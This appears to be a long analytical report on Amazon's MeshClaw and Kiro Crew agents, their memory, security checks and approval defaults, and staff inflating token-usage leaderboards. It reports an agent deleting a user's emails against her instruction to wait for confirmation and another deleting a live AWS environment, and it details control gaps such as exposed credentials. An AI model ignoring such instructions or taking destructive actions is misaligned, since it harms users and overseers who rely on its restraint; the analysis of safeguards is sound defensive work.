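The task runner saves its progress as it goes. After a crash, a run that uses Git resumes with its completed steps intact. Without Git or a similar safeguard, the software can't detect whether an interrupted step had already changed something elsewhere, so it pauses the run and prompts the user to check.

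If the reviewing session breaks down, however, the software counts the step as passed so that the project can continue. Users can also turn off the tests. A project left alone for ten hours may therefore finish with some steps unchecked.

### Subagents

When an incident spans several repositories, the main agent can give each one to a separate subagent, and the subagents can search at the same time. The main agent can decide when to split the work, so the user doesn't have to request it.

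Each subagent receives its task and the user's preferences, lessons and project context, but not the parent's conversation. Kiro designed it this way to keep the main session short and stop the agents from interfering with each other. The parent therefore has to include any relevant details from the conversation in the task. If the engineer mentioned that the fault began at 14:10 and the parent leaves that out, the subagent may search the wrong part of the log.

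As each subagent finishes, the Gateway adds its result to the parent's conversation, and the parent combines the findings. If the output is long, the parent gets a summary, and the full version stays available for about an hour. A subagent can run for three hours and make 1,000 tool calls. The user can stop one early and keep what it has produced, or retry a failed one with a new subagent. If a subagent goes quiet, the dashboard marks it as stalled but leaves it running, since it may still be doing useful work.

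Splitting a task isn't always worthwhile. Kiro's September documentation describes a rule against giving work to a single subagent without a reason, such as getting a review from an agent that hasn't seen the earlier reasoning. The software records the model's stated reason but doesn't treat it as proof. Subagents also make their own model calls, which may partly explain why some developers, according to InfoQ, are concerned that Kiro Crew can consume tokens much faster than Kiro CLI.

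### Memory

Every new session receives preferences and project notes from two files. According to the documentation Kiro published with the August release, the software rewrites both files after every 30 messages. This clears out old information but could also drop something that is still true.

The software also keeps a history. When a session has been idle for three hours, it adds a summary of the conversation to that day's file. New sessions receive less and less of this history as it ages:

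| Age of the history | What a new session receives |
|---|---|
| Under 14 days | Full entries |
| 14 to 60 days | The first entry for each day and the number of entries |
| 61 to 180 days | The date and the number of entries |
| 181 to 364 days | Nothing, though the file stays on disk |
| 365 days or more | Nothing, because the software deletes the file |

This could be a problem in the builders' Friday-afternoon story, in which the engineer can ask the agents to look up what was done in a similar incident. If that incident happened three months ago, the history gives a new session only a date and a number. The short notes about past events that the Gateway adds to later messages can help here. The software discards irrelevant notes and ranks the rest by this formula:

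score = similarity × (0.7 + 0.3 × importance) × e^(−0.03 × age in days)

Similarity measures how closely the note matches the user's message. The last part of the formula halves the score about every 23 days, so a three-month-old note has about 7 per cent of its original score. The software selects up to eight notes, so an old one can still reach the model if few newer notes match.

Every note loses the same proportion of its score each day, and importance only raises the starting score. The formula therefore doesn't quite match Kiro's claim that important memories fade more slowly. If importance runs from 0 to 1, the most important note takes about 12 days longer to fall to the same score as an equally relevant note of no importance.

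The software saves lessons from corrections, either at once, when the user says to remember a rule, or later, when it writes the history and finds corrections in the conversation. SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro Crew, an autonomous agentic orchestrator for 24/7 code development* (2026) gives the example of a tool that keeps rejecting requests until an agent reformats them. The agent can record this so that later sessions don't repeat the mistake.

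New sessions receive the lessons with an instruction to always follow them, so a bad lesson can cause trouble for a long time. In one of Kiro's examples, a user tells the agent not to store a particular value for reuse because it changes with every request. If the software saved this as a rule against storing any value, that rule would slow other programs for no reason. Users can edit or delete lessons, or limit them to one workspace.

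The software can also turn repeated work into a skill. If an engineer has an agent run the same tests and checks before every release, the software can save the procedure as a text file for later use. Kiro's guide to skills explains how to write one by hand, but not how many repetitions it takes before the software creates one.

### What "dreams overnight" probably means

In May, the Financial Times quoted the internal memo's line that MeshClaw "dreams overnight". The phrase most likely refers to the background work of turning recent conversations into long-term memory.

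OpenClaw, which inspired MeshClaw, has a memory feature with almost the same name. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes a job that runs at 3 a.m. by default. The job sorts recent material, looks for recurring themes and moves the most useful items into a permanent file. OpenAI also uses "dreaming" for the way ChatGPT organises its memories in the background. In All Things Distributed's *The oldest architecture in computing* (2026), Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, compares Kiro Crew's memory to the way the brain consolidates memories during sleep.

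The link to the memo is only probable. Kiro's memory documentation doesn't use the word "dream", and the software doesn't do this work at a fixed hour. If an employee sends a last message at six in the evening, Kiro Crew updates the history at about nine. MeshClaw may have worked the same way in May, or it may have had a nightly job like OpenClaw's.

In the published software, this process changes stored files and database entries, which the Gateway can add to the context of later sessions. It doesn't retrain the language model. Finding lessons in a conversation almost certainly takes a model call, so an employee's agent could use some tokens in the evening even if the employee had given it no tasks.

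## What the agent is allowed to do

A MeshClaw agent acts with its user's access to files, code and workplace apps. In May, several Amazon employees told the Financial Times that this worried them, because the agent could make errors or do things its user hadn't intended. "The default security posture terrifies me," one said, apparently meaning the protections that apply before a user changes any settings. "I'm not about to let it go off and just do its own thing."

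Amazon replied that it was committed to developing and deploying generative AI safely and responsibly for its customers. The reply didn't describe any of MeshClaw's protections, and the worries came from staff, not customers. The newspaper doesn't report which setting the employee meant. Detailed information about the controls only became public with the August release.

### The eight checks

Telling an agent to be careful isn't a reliable control. OpenClaw deleted hundreds of Summer Yue's emails even though she had told it to wait for confirmation, according to TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know*. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. Such an instruction is just text in the model's context, and the model may not follow it. Kiro Crew therefore also has controls in the software around the model, which can block a tool call regardless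 of what the model has written.

Kiro's *Security*, a guide last updated on 12 October 2026, lists eight checks. In the first, the owner lock, the Gateway checks who sent a message. Slack allows one owner, while most of the other chat apps use a list of approved people. On WhatsApp, the owner can let others in a group talk to the agent, but those people get separate sessions without tools.

Next, the software checks the requested command against a list of denied commands, including those that erase the user's home folder, delete a database table or send code straight to a project's main branch. In the talk *Modern Security Basics from the Five Kiro Brothers*, Katoh (2026), an IT architect who had studied the public code, counted 139 rules in version 0.3.0. Of these, 47 covered the destruction of AWS resources, 48 covered reading credentials or sending them elsewhere, and six protected Kiro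 Crew's own controls. Users can switch off many of the rules.

The governance ceiling lets an organisation set limits that an agent can't loosen. A company-wide policy can combine with a narrower profile for one task, and the agent can do only what both allow. For example, if the policy permits terminal commands and Slack messages but the profile for a morning brief permits only Slack messages, the agent preparing the brief can't run commands. Administrators can publish one policy for every machine. However, Katoh found that the policy file doesn't exist until someone writes it, so the ceiling may not limit the agent at all on a new installation.

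The fourth check blocks the agent's file tools from opening places that usually hold credentials, such as the folders for AWS keys and for the SSH keys people use to log in to other computers.

Tool approval then determines whether a person has to agree to the call. With interactive approval, the user can accept or reject the request. The user can also trust that exact command, or the whole tool, for the rest of the session. A setting called Autopilot approves every tool for the session, but denied commands and protected files stay blocked.

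Input validation checks the form of a call, including its length and the type of each value. It can reject a word where a tool requires a number, but it can't detect when a valid number belongs to the wrong customer.

The operating-system sandbox hides certain folders from any program the agent starts. Its "auto" mode hides credentials for Google's and Microsoft's clouds but leaves the AWS and SSH folders visible, because many users want the agent to run AWS commands and fetch code over SSH. So in this mode, the sandbox doesn't stop an agent from changing things in its user's AWS account. A "strict" mode hides those folders too. If Kiro Crew can't apply the sandbox on a computer, it won't start the agent unless the user has explicitly accepted the risk.

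Output redaction, the last check, removes text that looks like a password or key before a reply reaches the chat. If the agent tries to send a file that seems to contain a credential, the owner must approve the delivery by typing a command on the computer that runs the Gateway. That command doesn't work while the agent has permission to operate the keyboard and mouse, so the agent can't approve its own request.

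Katoh shows that the eight listed checks apply at different points rather than one after another. The owner lock checks a message before any session receives it. Denied commands, the governance ceiling, protected files and tool approval are all part of one gate for tool calls. The sandbox surrounds the running programs, and redaction applies to output. Katoh couldn't establish where input validation runs.

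### A harmless request and a destructive one

Suppose an engineer asks the agent in Slack, "Which of my test servers are running?" The message comes from the owner, so the agent accepts it. The model requests an AWS command that lists servers. The command isn't on the denied list, the engineer's company has set no policy against it, and the call doesn't open a protected file directly. It needs no individual approval under the default in the October guide. Its inputs are valid, and the sandbox leaves the AWS credentials available, so the command runs. The answer contains server names but no credentials, so redaction changes nothing.

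The engineer then writes, "Optimise them." Kiro's *Security considerations*, a June guide to Kiro CLI, warns that a request like this might lead the agent to terminate running servers. If the model tries to run the AWS command that does this, the owner lock doesn't stop it, because the request came from the owner, but the denied-command check does. The engineer doesn't get an approval prompt, so they can't approve the command by mistake, and Autopilot wouldn't change the result.

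When the software refuses a command, it tells the model which actions are allowed instead. This should make the model less likely to keep requesting the same command. The engineer might then get a list of idle servers and decide which ones to shut down.

### The audit log

Kiro Crew records every tool call, approval and refusal in an audit log. An engineer who finds in the morning that a file has changed can use the log to check whether an agent changed it and which command it used. The log also includes messages that the owner lock rejected.

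The software signs log entries with HMAC, which combines an entry's text with a secret key to produce a short code. Someone who later edits the entry without the key can't work out the matching code, and a command that verifies the log will find the mismatch. Kiro leaves the key out of the program's backups and creates a new one when a user restores from a backup, so the signatures stay tied to the machine that wrote them.

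A valid signature is evidence that nobody has altered the record, but not that the action was a good idea. Any damage may already have happened by the time someone reads the log.

### How the defaults changed

The eight checks matter less to most people than the settings they start with, since many users never change them. Kiro's published material from 2026 isn't consistent about these:

| Date | Document | Tool approval | Sandbox |
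|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Kiro CLI security guide | Required for everything except reading files | Not mentioned |
| 4 August | Kiro Crew's first release notes | No default given | "Opt-in" |
| Early August | Kiro Crew's README | Interactive, in a sample configuration | "Auto", in the same sample |
| 12 October | Kiro Crew security guide | Automatic by default | "Auto" by default |

The sample configuration may not show the default, but Kiro's August README also presents interactive approval as one of the main controls and describes trust for a session as a way to reduce repeated prompts. Prompts were therefore probably normal at launch, and Kiro seems to have changed the default within about ten weeks.

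The October guide gives no reason for a change. The most likely reason is that interactive approval works badly for unattended jobs. A permission request made at three in the morning may expire before anyone sees it, and the software then declines the call. Automatic approval lets the job finish, but nobody reviews an action before it happens. The same guide advises using Autopilot sparingly because it removes human review, although the default already lets most calls proceed without a prompt.

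The sandbox may have changed less than the table suggests. It was probably on by default from the start, although Kiro's first release notes call it "opt-in", which normally means off until the user turns it on. The README from the same week says that on Windows, where Kiro Crew had no equivalent protection, it wouldn't run the agent's programs until the user agreed to run them unprotected. That would be strange behaviour if the sandbox were normally off, so the release notes were probably loosely worded.

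Some later changes made the program stricter. Kiro tightened the rules on which commands count as already approved, so users had to approve some of them again. Kiro's *First-Class Windows and Linux, a Secrets Vault, and a Code-Editing Dashboard* introduced an encrypted store for passwords and keys, which were previously kept in a configuration file. It also introduced limits on the memory and processes an agent can use on Windows. Since version 0.13.0 in November, Kiro Crew on Linux has held back unrecognised changes to its main settings files until the user accepts them.

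Kiro Crew LTS, Kiro's edition for organisations, handles approval differently. According to Kiro's *Changelog*, automatic approval stays off unless an administrator writes a rule that allows it, and access to messaging apps is also off until a rule permits it. Amazon employees using MeshClaw were in much the same position as this edition's users, but the edition didn't exist in May.

### Limits of the checks

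The README warns that no security layer removes the need to protect credentials and review actions that could do serious harm. Tools that the owner has approved in advance can skip some of the checks, and when Kiro Crew uses another company's agent, it may not apply its rules to some calls or log them. Redaction covers what the agent writes, so it doesn't protect a password that the user pastes into the chat.

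According to Katoh, when the governance check fails with some errors, Kiro Crew lets a model's tool call continue because the denied-command and protected-file checks still apply. It blocks calls from installed Apps, which have no equivalent later check. Katoh considers this logical, but it makes the list of denied commands important, and that list covers only known dangers. An organisation that wants firm limits on files, networks or particular tools has to write them into a policy.

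A bigger problem is that an action can pass every check and still be wrong. In an example from Kiro's June guide, a request to "clean up old files" ends with the loss of an important configuration file. Programmers delete individual files all the time, so a rule against doing so would make the agent useless for much ordinary work. The software can recognise a command to erase the whole home folder, but it cannot detect that an old-looking file is the only copy of something a colleague needs.

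Human approval helps only if the person notices a mistake. Kiro Crew can show several waiting calls together and let the user approve them all with one click. The confirmation lists every command, but someone in a hurry may not read them closely. The user can also reject one call and keep the rest, which is safer if they know which one is wrong.

Version 0.13.0 turned on a guard against calls that use guessed ID numbers. Suppose a model makes two calls in the same step, one to look up a customer's support ticket and one to close ticket 4821. The search hasn't returned a result yet, so the number may be a guess. Kiro blocks the second call if the number hasn't already appeared in the agent's work. The guard would still let the agent close the wrong ticket if an earlier search had returned it.

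The damage an agent can do depends on the access it has. In December 2025, before MeshClaw spread through Amazon, an AI agent caused a 13-hour outage at AWS by deleting and recreating a live environment, according to Axios, which cited the Financial Times. Axios reported that a person had set the agent's permissions incorrectly.

Amazon disputed that AI was the cause. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a person making the change by hand. It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

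Both accounts say the permissions were wrong. Amazon is right that correct permissions would have prevented the deletion, whether a person or an agent attempted it. But an agent chooses its own steps, and a person with the same access might not have deleted a live environment. Neither account says what the agent's instructions were or whether anyone approved the deletion.

Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems. This control is outside the agent, so it doesn't depend on recognising a dangerous command. Similarly, Kiro's June guide recommends that people who turn off approval prompts give the agent AWS credentials with as few permissions as possible, which can prevent it from deleting a live environment by mistake.

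### Outside reviews and known flaws

Nobody appears to have published a formal independent audit of MeshClaw or Kiro Crew. The most detailed outside review is Katoh's talk of 26 August, based on one engineer's study of the code and documentation and prepared with help from Kiro CLI. Katoh did not systematically try to break in. He liked the program enough to use it daily, but considered careful security settings essential because it gives agents so much power. According to notes added later, version 0.4.0, released within days of the talk, fixed several flaws in how the program approved and validated tool calls.

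Kiro CLI, the software underneath MeshClaw, also had a flaw. On 22 May, AWS (2026) disclosed a problem in its approval prompt that could let someone with local access run tools without the user's permission. Version 1.28.0 fixed it. Kiro CLI had reached version 2.0.0 in April, so people who kept it up to date probably had the fix before the announcement. Amazon hasn't said whether the flaw affected MeshClaw, which may have communicated with Kiro CLI in a different way.

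On 4 August, the day Kiro Crew came out, AWS (2026) disclosed another flaw, this time in the Windows versions of Kiro's desktop editor and command-line tool. Opening a folder that contained a planted program could make Kiro run it. Outside researchers, including a team from Compass Security, had reported the problem, and AWS had fixed it in newer versions. Neither disclosure shows that anyone used these flaws against Amazon, but the first does show that an approval prompt can have faults.

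### What protections MeshClaw had in May

Kiro's launch announcement describes the software as "built to be safe from the first commit" and mentions the sandbox and denied commands. If that is literally true, MeshClaw had some form of these protections when employees spoke to the Financial Times. But the builders were promoting their product, and the announcement doesn't give the date they added each protection.

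The protections may have been in place despite the employee's fear. A program can block the most destructive commands and still do a lot without asking, which would fit the complaint about letting it "do its own thing". MeshClaw may have had automatic approval in May, as Kiro Crew did by October, or the employee may have objected to something else, such as how much access it had. Amazon hasn't published the default settings from that time.

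## How MeshClaw activity could raise AI-usage figures

In early 2026, Amazon measured its employees' AI use in at least two ways. It wanted more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI each week, and it had begun to track token use on internal leaderboards. A developer can count towards the weekly target by asking a chatbot one question, but token totals have no upper limit, so an agent can keep raising them overnight when the developer isn't working.

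### The 80 per cent target

The target, which the Financial Times reported in May, applies to developers as a group. In a department of 1,000 developers, at least 801 would have to use AI at least once a week. A developer who asked Kiro a single question would count as much as one who ran agents all week. Amazon hasn't published its definition of use, so it isn't clear whether a scheduled job would count while the employee who set it up was on holiday. If it did, one small job a week would be enough for that employee to count as a user.

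The target therefore gave developers a reason to use AI, but hardly any reason to use it heavily. A manager whose team stood at 70 per cent needed more people to try the tools, because heavier use by existing users would not have raised the figure.

Amazon's retail division had a separate goal for AI adoption. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026) summarises an internal document that Business Insider obtained in April. The division wanted 80 per cent of its engineering teams to adopt "AI-native" practices, and about 60 per cent had done so by February. This goal measured how teams worked, unlike the weekly target, which counted individual developers. The division also tracked monthly users, deployments per engineer each week, and how often engineers produced something with AI tools or gave feedback on them.

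Two people with knowledge of the tracking told The Information, for *How Amazon Tracks Employee AI Usage*, that an internal system called Clarity recorded how often employees used AI tools and how often they came to the office.

### How an agent's tokens add up

An agent's token use depends on how often it runs and how much text passes through the model each time. Because the software sends the accumulated context with every call, the total has to include the context at each turn:

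tokens = runs × the sum over all turns of (context read + text written)

Suppose an employee has an agent check the team's open pull requests and report anything new. The numbers here are invented, but any agent of this kind follows the same pattern. Each run takes eight turns. The context starts with 20,000 tokens of standing instructions, stored memory and the list of tools, and grows by 1,000 tokens a turn. The model writes 500 tokens each turn.

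The model reads 20,000 tokens in the first turn and 1,000 more in each turn after that, reaching 27,000 in the eighth, for a total of 188,000 over the eight turns. It also writes 4,000 tokens, so one run uses 192,000, although the finished report might be only a few sentences long.

If the employee starts the agent four times during the working day and reads each report, the day's total is 768,000 tokens. If a schedule starts the same agent every 15 minutes, it runs 96 times in 24 hours and uses about 18.4 million tokens, 24 times as much, and the employee only has to set up the job once. Over a full week, the scheduled job would use about 129 million tokens, compared with 3.84 million for five days of manual runs.

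A script could make the same check 96 times a day without using any tokens. An employee who replaced the agent with a script would reduce both Amazon's token use and their own total by 18.4 million tokens a day. A leaderboard that ranked people by tokens would show this more efficient choice as a drop in AI use.

A daily total of that size might not have looked unusual. According to Roytburg, a similar employee-built leaderboard at Meta, called "Claudeonomics", recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days for about 85,000 workers. That is about 23.5 million tokens per worker per day.

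More frequent runs aren't the only way to raise the total. Longer runs use disproportionately more, because each extra turn adds text that the model has to read again in every later turn. For a run of n turns, the example becomes:

tokens per run = n × 20,500 + 1,000 × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

With eight turns, this gives the same 192,000 tokens. With 16 turns, it gives 448,000, so doubling the length of the run multiplies its tokens by about 2.3. Each subagent adds its own context, with instructions and tools that the model must read at every turn.

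The calculation so far also assumes that every scheduled run starts a new session. In Kiro Crew, recurring jobs reuse one session by default, so each run would start with the text of the earlier ones. If the context kept growing at the same rate, the second run would use 256,000 tokens and the tenth would use 768,000, as many as all four attended runs together. Eventually the software would replace the older text with a summary, and the runs would use fewer tokens. It isn't publicly known whether MeshClaw handled repeated jobs this way in May.

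An employee could therefore build up a large total without meaning to. Kiro's scheduling guide describes a "minimal context" setting, but the employee would have to turn it on. If it cut the starting text in the example from 20,000 tokens to 10,000, each run would use 112,000 tokens instead of 192,000. By November, the dashboard showed the credits used by each scheduled run, which would help anyone who checked it notice a wasteful job. A high token count alone can't show whether an employee was trying to climb a leaderboard or had forgotten about an old job.

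### What the count may have included

The example counts every token the model reads, including text it read a moment earlier. Companies that run models can often avoid reprocessing repeated text by saving the earlier results, a technique called prompt caching. According to its customer information, Kiro uses prompt caching when available, so some of the text in MeshClaw's requests may well have been cached too.

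Cached text can appear in usage figures in different ways. GitHub's *Per-model token breakdown in the usage report* (2026) describes a report for customers of its Copilot coding assistant that gives separate amounts for input, output, text written to the cache and text read from it. Amazon hasn't disclosed whether its leaderboards counted cached text in full, gave it less weight or left it out.

The choice makes a big difference to the figures. In the example, the model reads 188,000 tokens in a run, of which 27,000 are new and 161,000 were already in the context at the previous turn.

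| Tokens counted | One run | Four attended runs | Every 15 minutes for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text read and written | 192,000 | 768,000 | 18,432,000 |
| New text read, and text written | 31,000 | 124,000 | 2,976,000 |
| Text written only | 4,000 | 16,000 | 384,000 |

The scheduled job's total is still 24 times that of the attended runs in every row, so a different counting method would have lowered the numbers without removing the advantage of leaving an agent running. The gap would narrow somewhat if the cache also lasted between runs and the leaderboard ignored cached text, because runs 15 minutes apart would be more likely to reuse that text than runs several hours apart.

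### Who could see the figures

At first, Amazon posted AI-usage statistics for whole teams. By the time of the Financial Times report on 12 May, it had limited access to each employee's figures to that employee and their managers. This would have reduced competition between colleagues, but it did not help employees who were mainly worried about their managers.

Amazon had told staff that it wouldn't use the token statistics in performance evaluations. A person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the company discouraged managers from judging performance by token use. Several employees still believed that managers were monitoring the data. "Managers are looking at it," said one, who added that tracking created "perverse incentives" and that some people were very competitive about it.

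These accounts don't directly contradict each other. A manager can look at a figure without using it in a formal evaluation, and Amazon evidently let managers look. But an employee can't easily check how the figure affected a manager's opinion, so even someone who believed the assurance might have decided that a high number was safer than a low one.

A later report further supports the employees' worries. One employee admitted to 404 Media, a technology news site, that they had cheated on the leaderboard after management told them they weren't using AI enough. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees found ways to game* (2026) adds that management told them this during a performance review. If the account is accurate, at least one manager brought up an employee's AI use in a performance review, where Amazon had said token statistics wouldn't count.

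It doesn't prove that the manager broke the rule. The manager may have looked at how often the employee used AI, perhaps in Clarity, or may just have had an impression from working with them. In the published accounts, the employee didn't say that a token total had affected their rating or pay. Still, an employee who is told in a review to use AI more has a clear reason to raise the number, whatever the evaluation policy is.

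In reply to the later reports, Amazon said it "does not mandate teams to use AI tools or track their usage", according to Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* (2026). Tech Newsday took this to mean that Amazon doesn't track employees' usage as a performance metric, though the statement can look like a denial that Amazon tracked AI use at all. In Business Insider's *Amazon Shuts Down AI Leaderboard After Employee ‘Tokenmaxxing’* (2026), the company's spokesperson said that teams were free to decide how to use AI tools and how to track that use.

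The Business Insider version suggests Amazon meant that it didn't require teams to track AI use, and all three accounts add that the company measures tokens to understand costs. Amazon's claim that it doesn't require teams to use AI is harder to reconcile with the 80 per cent target. A target isn't strictly an order to any one team, but it may have felt like one to employees whose managers were trying to meet it.

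### What employees said about MeshClaw

In May, the Financial Times reported that some employees said colleagues were using MeshClaw to automate extra, unnecessary activity so that they would use more tokens. The newspaper doesn't say how many employees made this claim. Its sources for MeshClaw's wide deployment and capabilities were three people familiar with the matter.

Only one quotation describes this directly. After complaining of "so much pressure" to use the tools, an employee said, "Some people are just using MeshClaw to maximise their token usage." No one quoted admitted to doing it. The article doesn't describe the unnecessary tasks, give anyone's token total or estimate how many employees took part.

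Its opening sentence goes further than this evidence, stating as fact that Amazon employees were automating non-essential tasks to show managers that they used AI more often. The employees who said this may well have had good grounds, since colleagues talk about such things and the team-wide statistics had been visible until shortly before. But if some of them were judging from a high number on a leaderboard, they could have mistaken a forgotten or badly designed job for a deliberate attempt to raise usage.

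404 Media's evidence is stronger in one respect, because some of its sources said they had deliberately cheated to climb the leaderboard themselves. According to Tech Newsday, the employee who had been criticised in a review said workers could automate prompts to produce a lot of AI activity unrelated to their jobs. The employee called improving the method and getting as much as possible through it "the most fun I've had at work", and didn't think they were the only one.

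The admissions are good evidence that people at Amazon inflated their AI use, but it isn't known whether these employees used MeshClaw to do it. Neither Tech Newsday nor Mediaweek mentions the tool in its account of the interviews, and 404 Media withheld the exact methods to protect its sources' anonymity. A scheduled MeshClaw job could automate prompts, but so could a short script that kept sending requests to Kiro CLI.

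HRD's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* summarises a second Financial Times report, from late May. People who heard the remarks told the newspaper that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, had told staff that a leaderboard had raised costs as workers padded their token use. Treadwell had no obvious reason to exaggerate a problem that embarrassed the company, so the practice was very likely real and large enough for senior management to notice.

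Treadwell's reported remarks were about the leaderboard and don't name MeshClaw either. People Matters' *Amazon's AI push backfires after employees drive up costs* reports that some staff used tools including Kiro and MeshClaw to generate extra activity, and heise online describes the same practice. But both were retelling the Financial Times' story and didn't interview anyone themselves, so the claim about MeshClaw still depends on the employees who spoke to the Financial Times.

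### KiroRank

Treadwell was talking about a leaderboard called KiroRank. Amazon says a group of employees had recently built it to make colleagues aware of how AI could speed up their work. It ranked people by their activity on Kiro, and Business Insider describes it as a tracker of token use. The full scoring method isn't public, so other activity may also have affected a person's rank.

KiroRank was connected to PhoneTool, Amazon's internal staff directory. Employees who used Kiro enough could earn PhoneTool awards, badges that appear beside a person's name when colleagues look them up. The awards had no reported effect on pay or promotion. Before the closure, Roytburg wrote that it was unclear whether high AI use at Amazon earned anyone much more than "brownie points".

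One worker told 404 Media that the KiroRank dashboard was open to people throughout the company, and that many of the comments under the closure announcement called for its return. Amazon told Fortune that KiroRank was still a beta, or trial, version and that only some employees used it. Both descriptions can be true, since far fewer people may use the dashboard regularly than can open it.

There was a reasonable case for giving employees an incentive to use AI. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without one. Luria also thought that if a company tells people they will succeed by using more of a resource, they will use more of it. Roytburg relates the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Employees could earn the same KiroRank badge whether they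 used Kiro productively or wasted tokens.

Amazon shut KiroRank down on 29 May, seventeen days after the Financial Times report about MeshClaw. The internal announcement said the dashboard and awards had achieved their goal of raising awareness of what AI could do for development work, now that so many people at the company knew the tools.

Some employees didn't believe this was the whole explanation. One suggested to 404 Media that management wanted to stop rewarding overconsumption. Others suspected the leaderboard was too easy to cheat.

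Treadwell's remarks that week largely support the employees. According to HRD's summary, the senior vice-president said people had created the leaderboard with "good intentions", but it had pushed up costs. "Please don’t use AI just for the sake of using AI," Treadwell told staff, encouraging them to use it instead for customers' problems, business problems and new ideas. The official reason may also have been true, because a scheme to spread awareness becomes less useful once most people are aware. But a senior executive would have had little need to warn staff about waste if awareness had been the only consideration.

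None of the accounts gives a figure for the cost of the extra tasks. HRD explains that Amazon had to pay for the computing capacity they used, while the employees who started them apparently paid nothing. The cost was probably small beside the roughly $200 billion that Amazon expected to spend on capital projects in 2026, most of it for AI and data centres, but it may still have mattered to the teams whose budgets covered it. Other companies were also starting to worry about such bills. Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, had said that the company used up its budget for the coding agent Claude Code by April.

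After KiroRank closed, Amazon called it "not a formal or approved tool" and said its creators never intended it to promote AI use for its own sake. As far as outsiders can tell, this is a fair description of who built the dashboard, but it doesn't cover all the tracking that the Financial Times had reported. The newspaper described more than one leaderboard and attributed the tracking to Amazon, and the company's own statement called KiroRank "one of the internal dashboards". Amazon also continued to measure token use for cost purposes. Employees who thought managers were watching the numbers could still have thought so after 29 May.

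### Whether KiroRank counted MeshClaw

Many accounts mention MeshClaw and KiroRank together. Work done through MeshClaw probably raised some employees' positions on KiroRank, but Amazon hasn't confirmed this.

MeshClaw activity could raise AI-usage figures mainly because MeshClaw ran on Kiro CLI, which in the August release requires the user's own Kiro sign-in. If MeshClaw worked the same way in May, an agent checking pull requests at 3 a.m. would have sent its requests through the employee's Kiro account. In Kiro's systems, those requests would have looked much like ones the employee had typed into a terminal.

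Kiro could also include this activity in a usage report. Its dashboard for administrators at customer companies summarises how their staff use both the desktop editor and the command-line version. KiroRank was a separate dashboard built by different people, but they may have used similar records. The subheading of the Financial Times article in May also links MeshClaw to a leaderboard, but the article doesn't name the leaderboard, and KiroRank wasn't the only one.

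This inference could be wrong in several ways. The employees who built KiroRank may have counted only activity in the desktop editor, or only prompts that a person typed. They may have filtered out MeshClaw's traffic, although the complaints about waste suggest they didn't filter much. MeshClaw may also have used a shared account in the spring, in which case its tokens wouldn't have appeared under an individual's name on any list that relied on Kiro accounts.

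The employees' claim could be correct even if KiroRank left MeshClaw out, because Amazon's other statistics may have combined tokens from all its AI tools. Someone who wanted a manager to see a higher number would have cared about that total, whether or not it earned them a badge.

### Normalised deployments

Amazon now uses a measure called "normalised deployments" to judge how well its developers use AI. HRD says it tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, while The Decoder describes it as a measure of useful AI-generated code. People Matters writes that Amazon had "increasingly relied" on the measure, so the company may have started using it before it closed KiroRank. Treadwell told staff to focus on building better products rather than on usage.

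Amazon hasn't published a formula. "Normalised" usually means adjusted to make comparisons fairer, for example by dividing a figure by the number of engineers. The retail division was already tracking weekly deployments per engineer in April, and the new measure may have developed from that, but none of the accounts connects them. It is also unclear how Amazon decides whether code is useful, or how much of a change AI has to write for the deployment to count.

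The change would remove the reward for running the hypothetical job that checks pull requests every 15 minutes. The job uses 18.4 million tokens a day but deploys nothing, so it would add nothing to the new figure. Replacing it with a script would no longer lower an employee's figure.

Employees could still try to inflate the new number. An engineer could split one change into five small ones and deploy each separately, and MeshClaw could start deployments for its user. This would take more effort than leaving an agent to run all night and be riskier, because each deployment changes software that other people depend on. Whether it would work depends on the adjustments Amazon makes.

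Normalised deployments, as press accounts describe the measure, may also leave out much of what Amazon says MeshClaw was for. An agent that sorts email, prepares a morning brief or finds the cause of an outage may save an engineer an hour without producing any code to deploy. The old count included that work but did not distinguish it from an equal amount of waste.

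## How much of the use was useful

Amazon has published two figures for how many people used MeshClaw, but neither measures how useful it was to them. In May, the company told the Financial Times that thousands of employees used the tool each day to automate repetitive tasks. In August, Kiro announced that more than 39,000 "Amazon builders" had adopted it in less than six months.

### What the two figures count

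The May figure of "thousands" could mean 3,000 or 30,000, but it describes daily use. People tend to stop using a tool that doesn't help them, so daily use is a better sign of value than the number who have ever tried it. However, a pointless job that runs every 15 minutes would also count as an automated repetitive task. Responding to a story about waste, Amazon called MeshClaw an example of "empowering teams" to experiment, according to Retail Gazette's *Amazon staff reportedly use internal AI tool to inflate usage metrics* (2026). In the published parts of its statement, Amazon doesn't address whether anyone needed the results.

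The August figure is more precise, but Kiro doesn't define "adopted". An employee who tried MeshClaw once in March could count as an adopter, and so could one who reads a morning brief from it every day. The Stack reports that Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said 39,000 builders "had used" the tool, which sounds like a running total. That would still include people who had stopped using MeshClaw and anyone who installed it only to use up tokens. If 5,000 people used it on a typical day in August (an invented number), about seven in eight adopters would not have used it that day.

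Amazon had roughly 350,000 corporate employees before it cut 30,000 jobs over the winter, according to the Guardian article *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (Bansal, 2026). The 39,000 adopters were therefore about one in eight of those who remained. InfoQ calls them all developers, but Kiro describes a community "across many roles, not just engineers", so it isn't clear what share of Amazon's developers used the tool.

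### What people used it for

Garman's three examples were on-call duty, incidents that span several code repositories, and a morning brief. All are plausible uses for an agent, because a person would otherwise have to collect information from several places. Garman spoke of "taking the toil out of an on-call rotation", but the remarks quoted in The Stack include no estimate of the hours saved.

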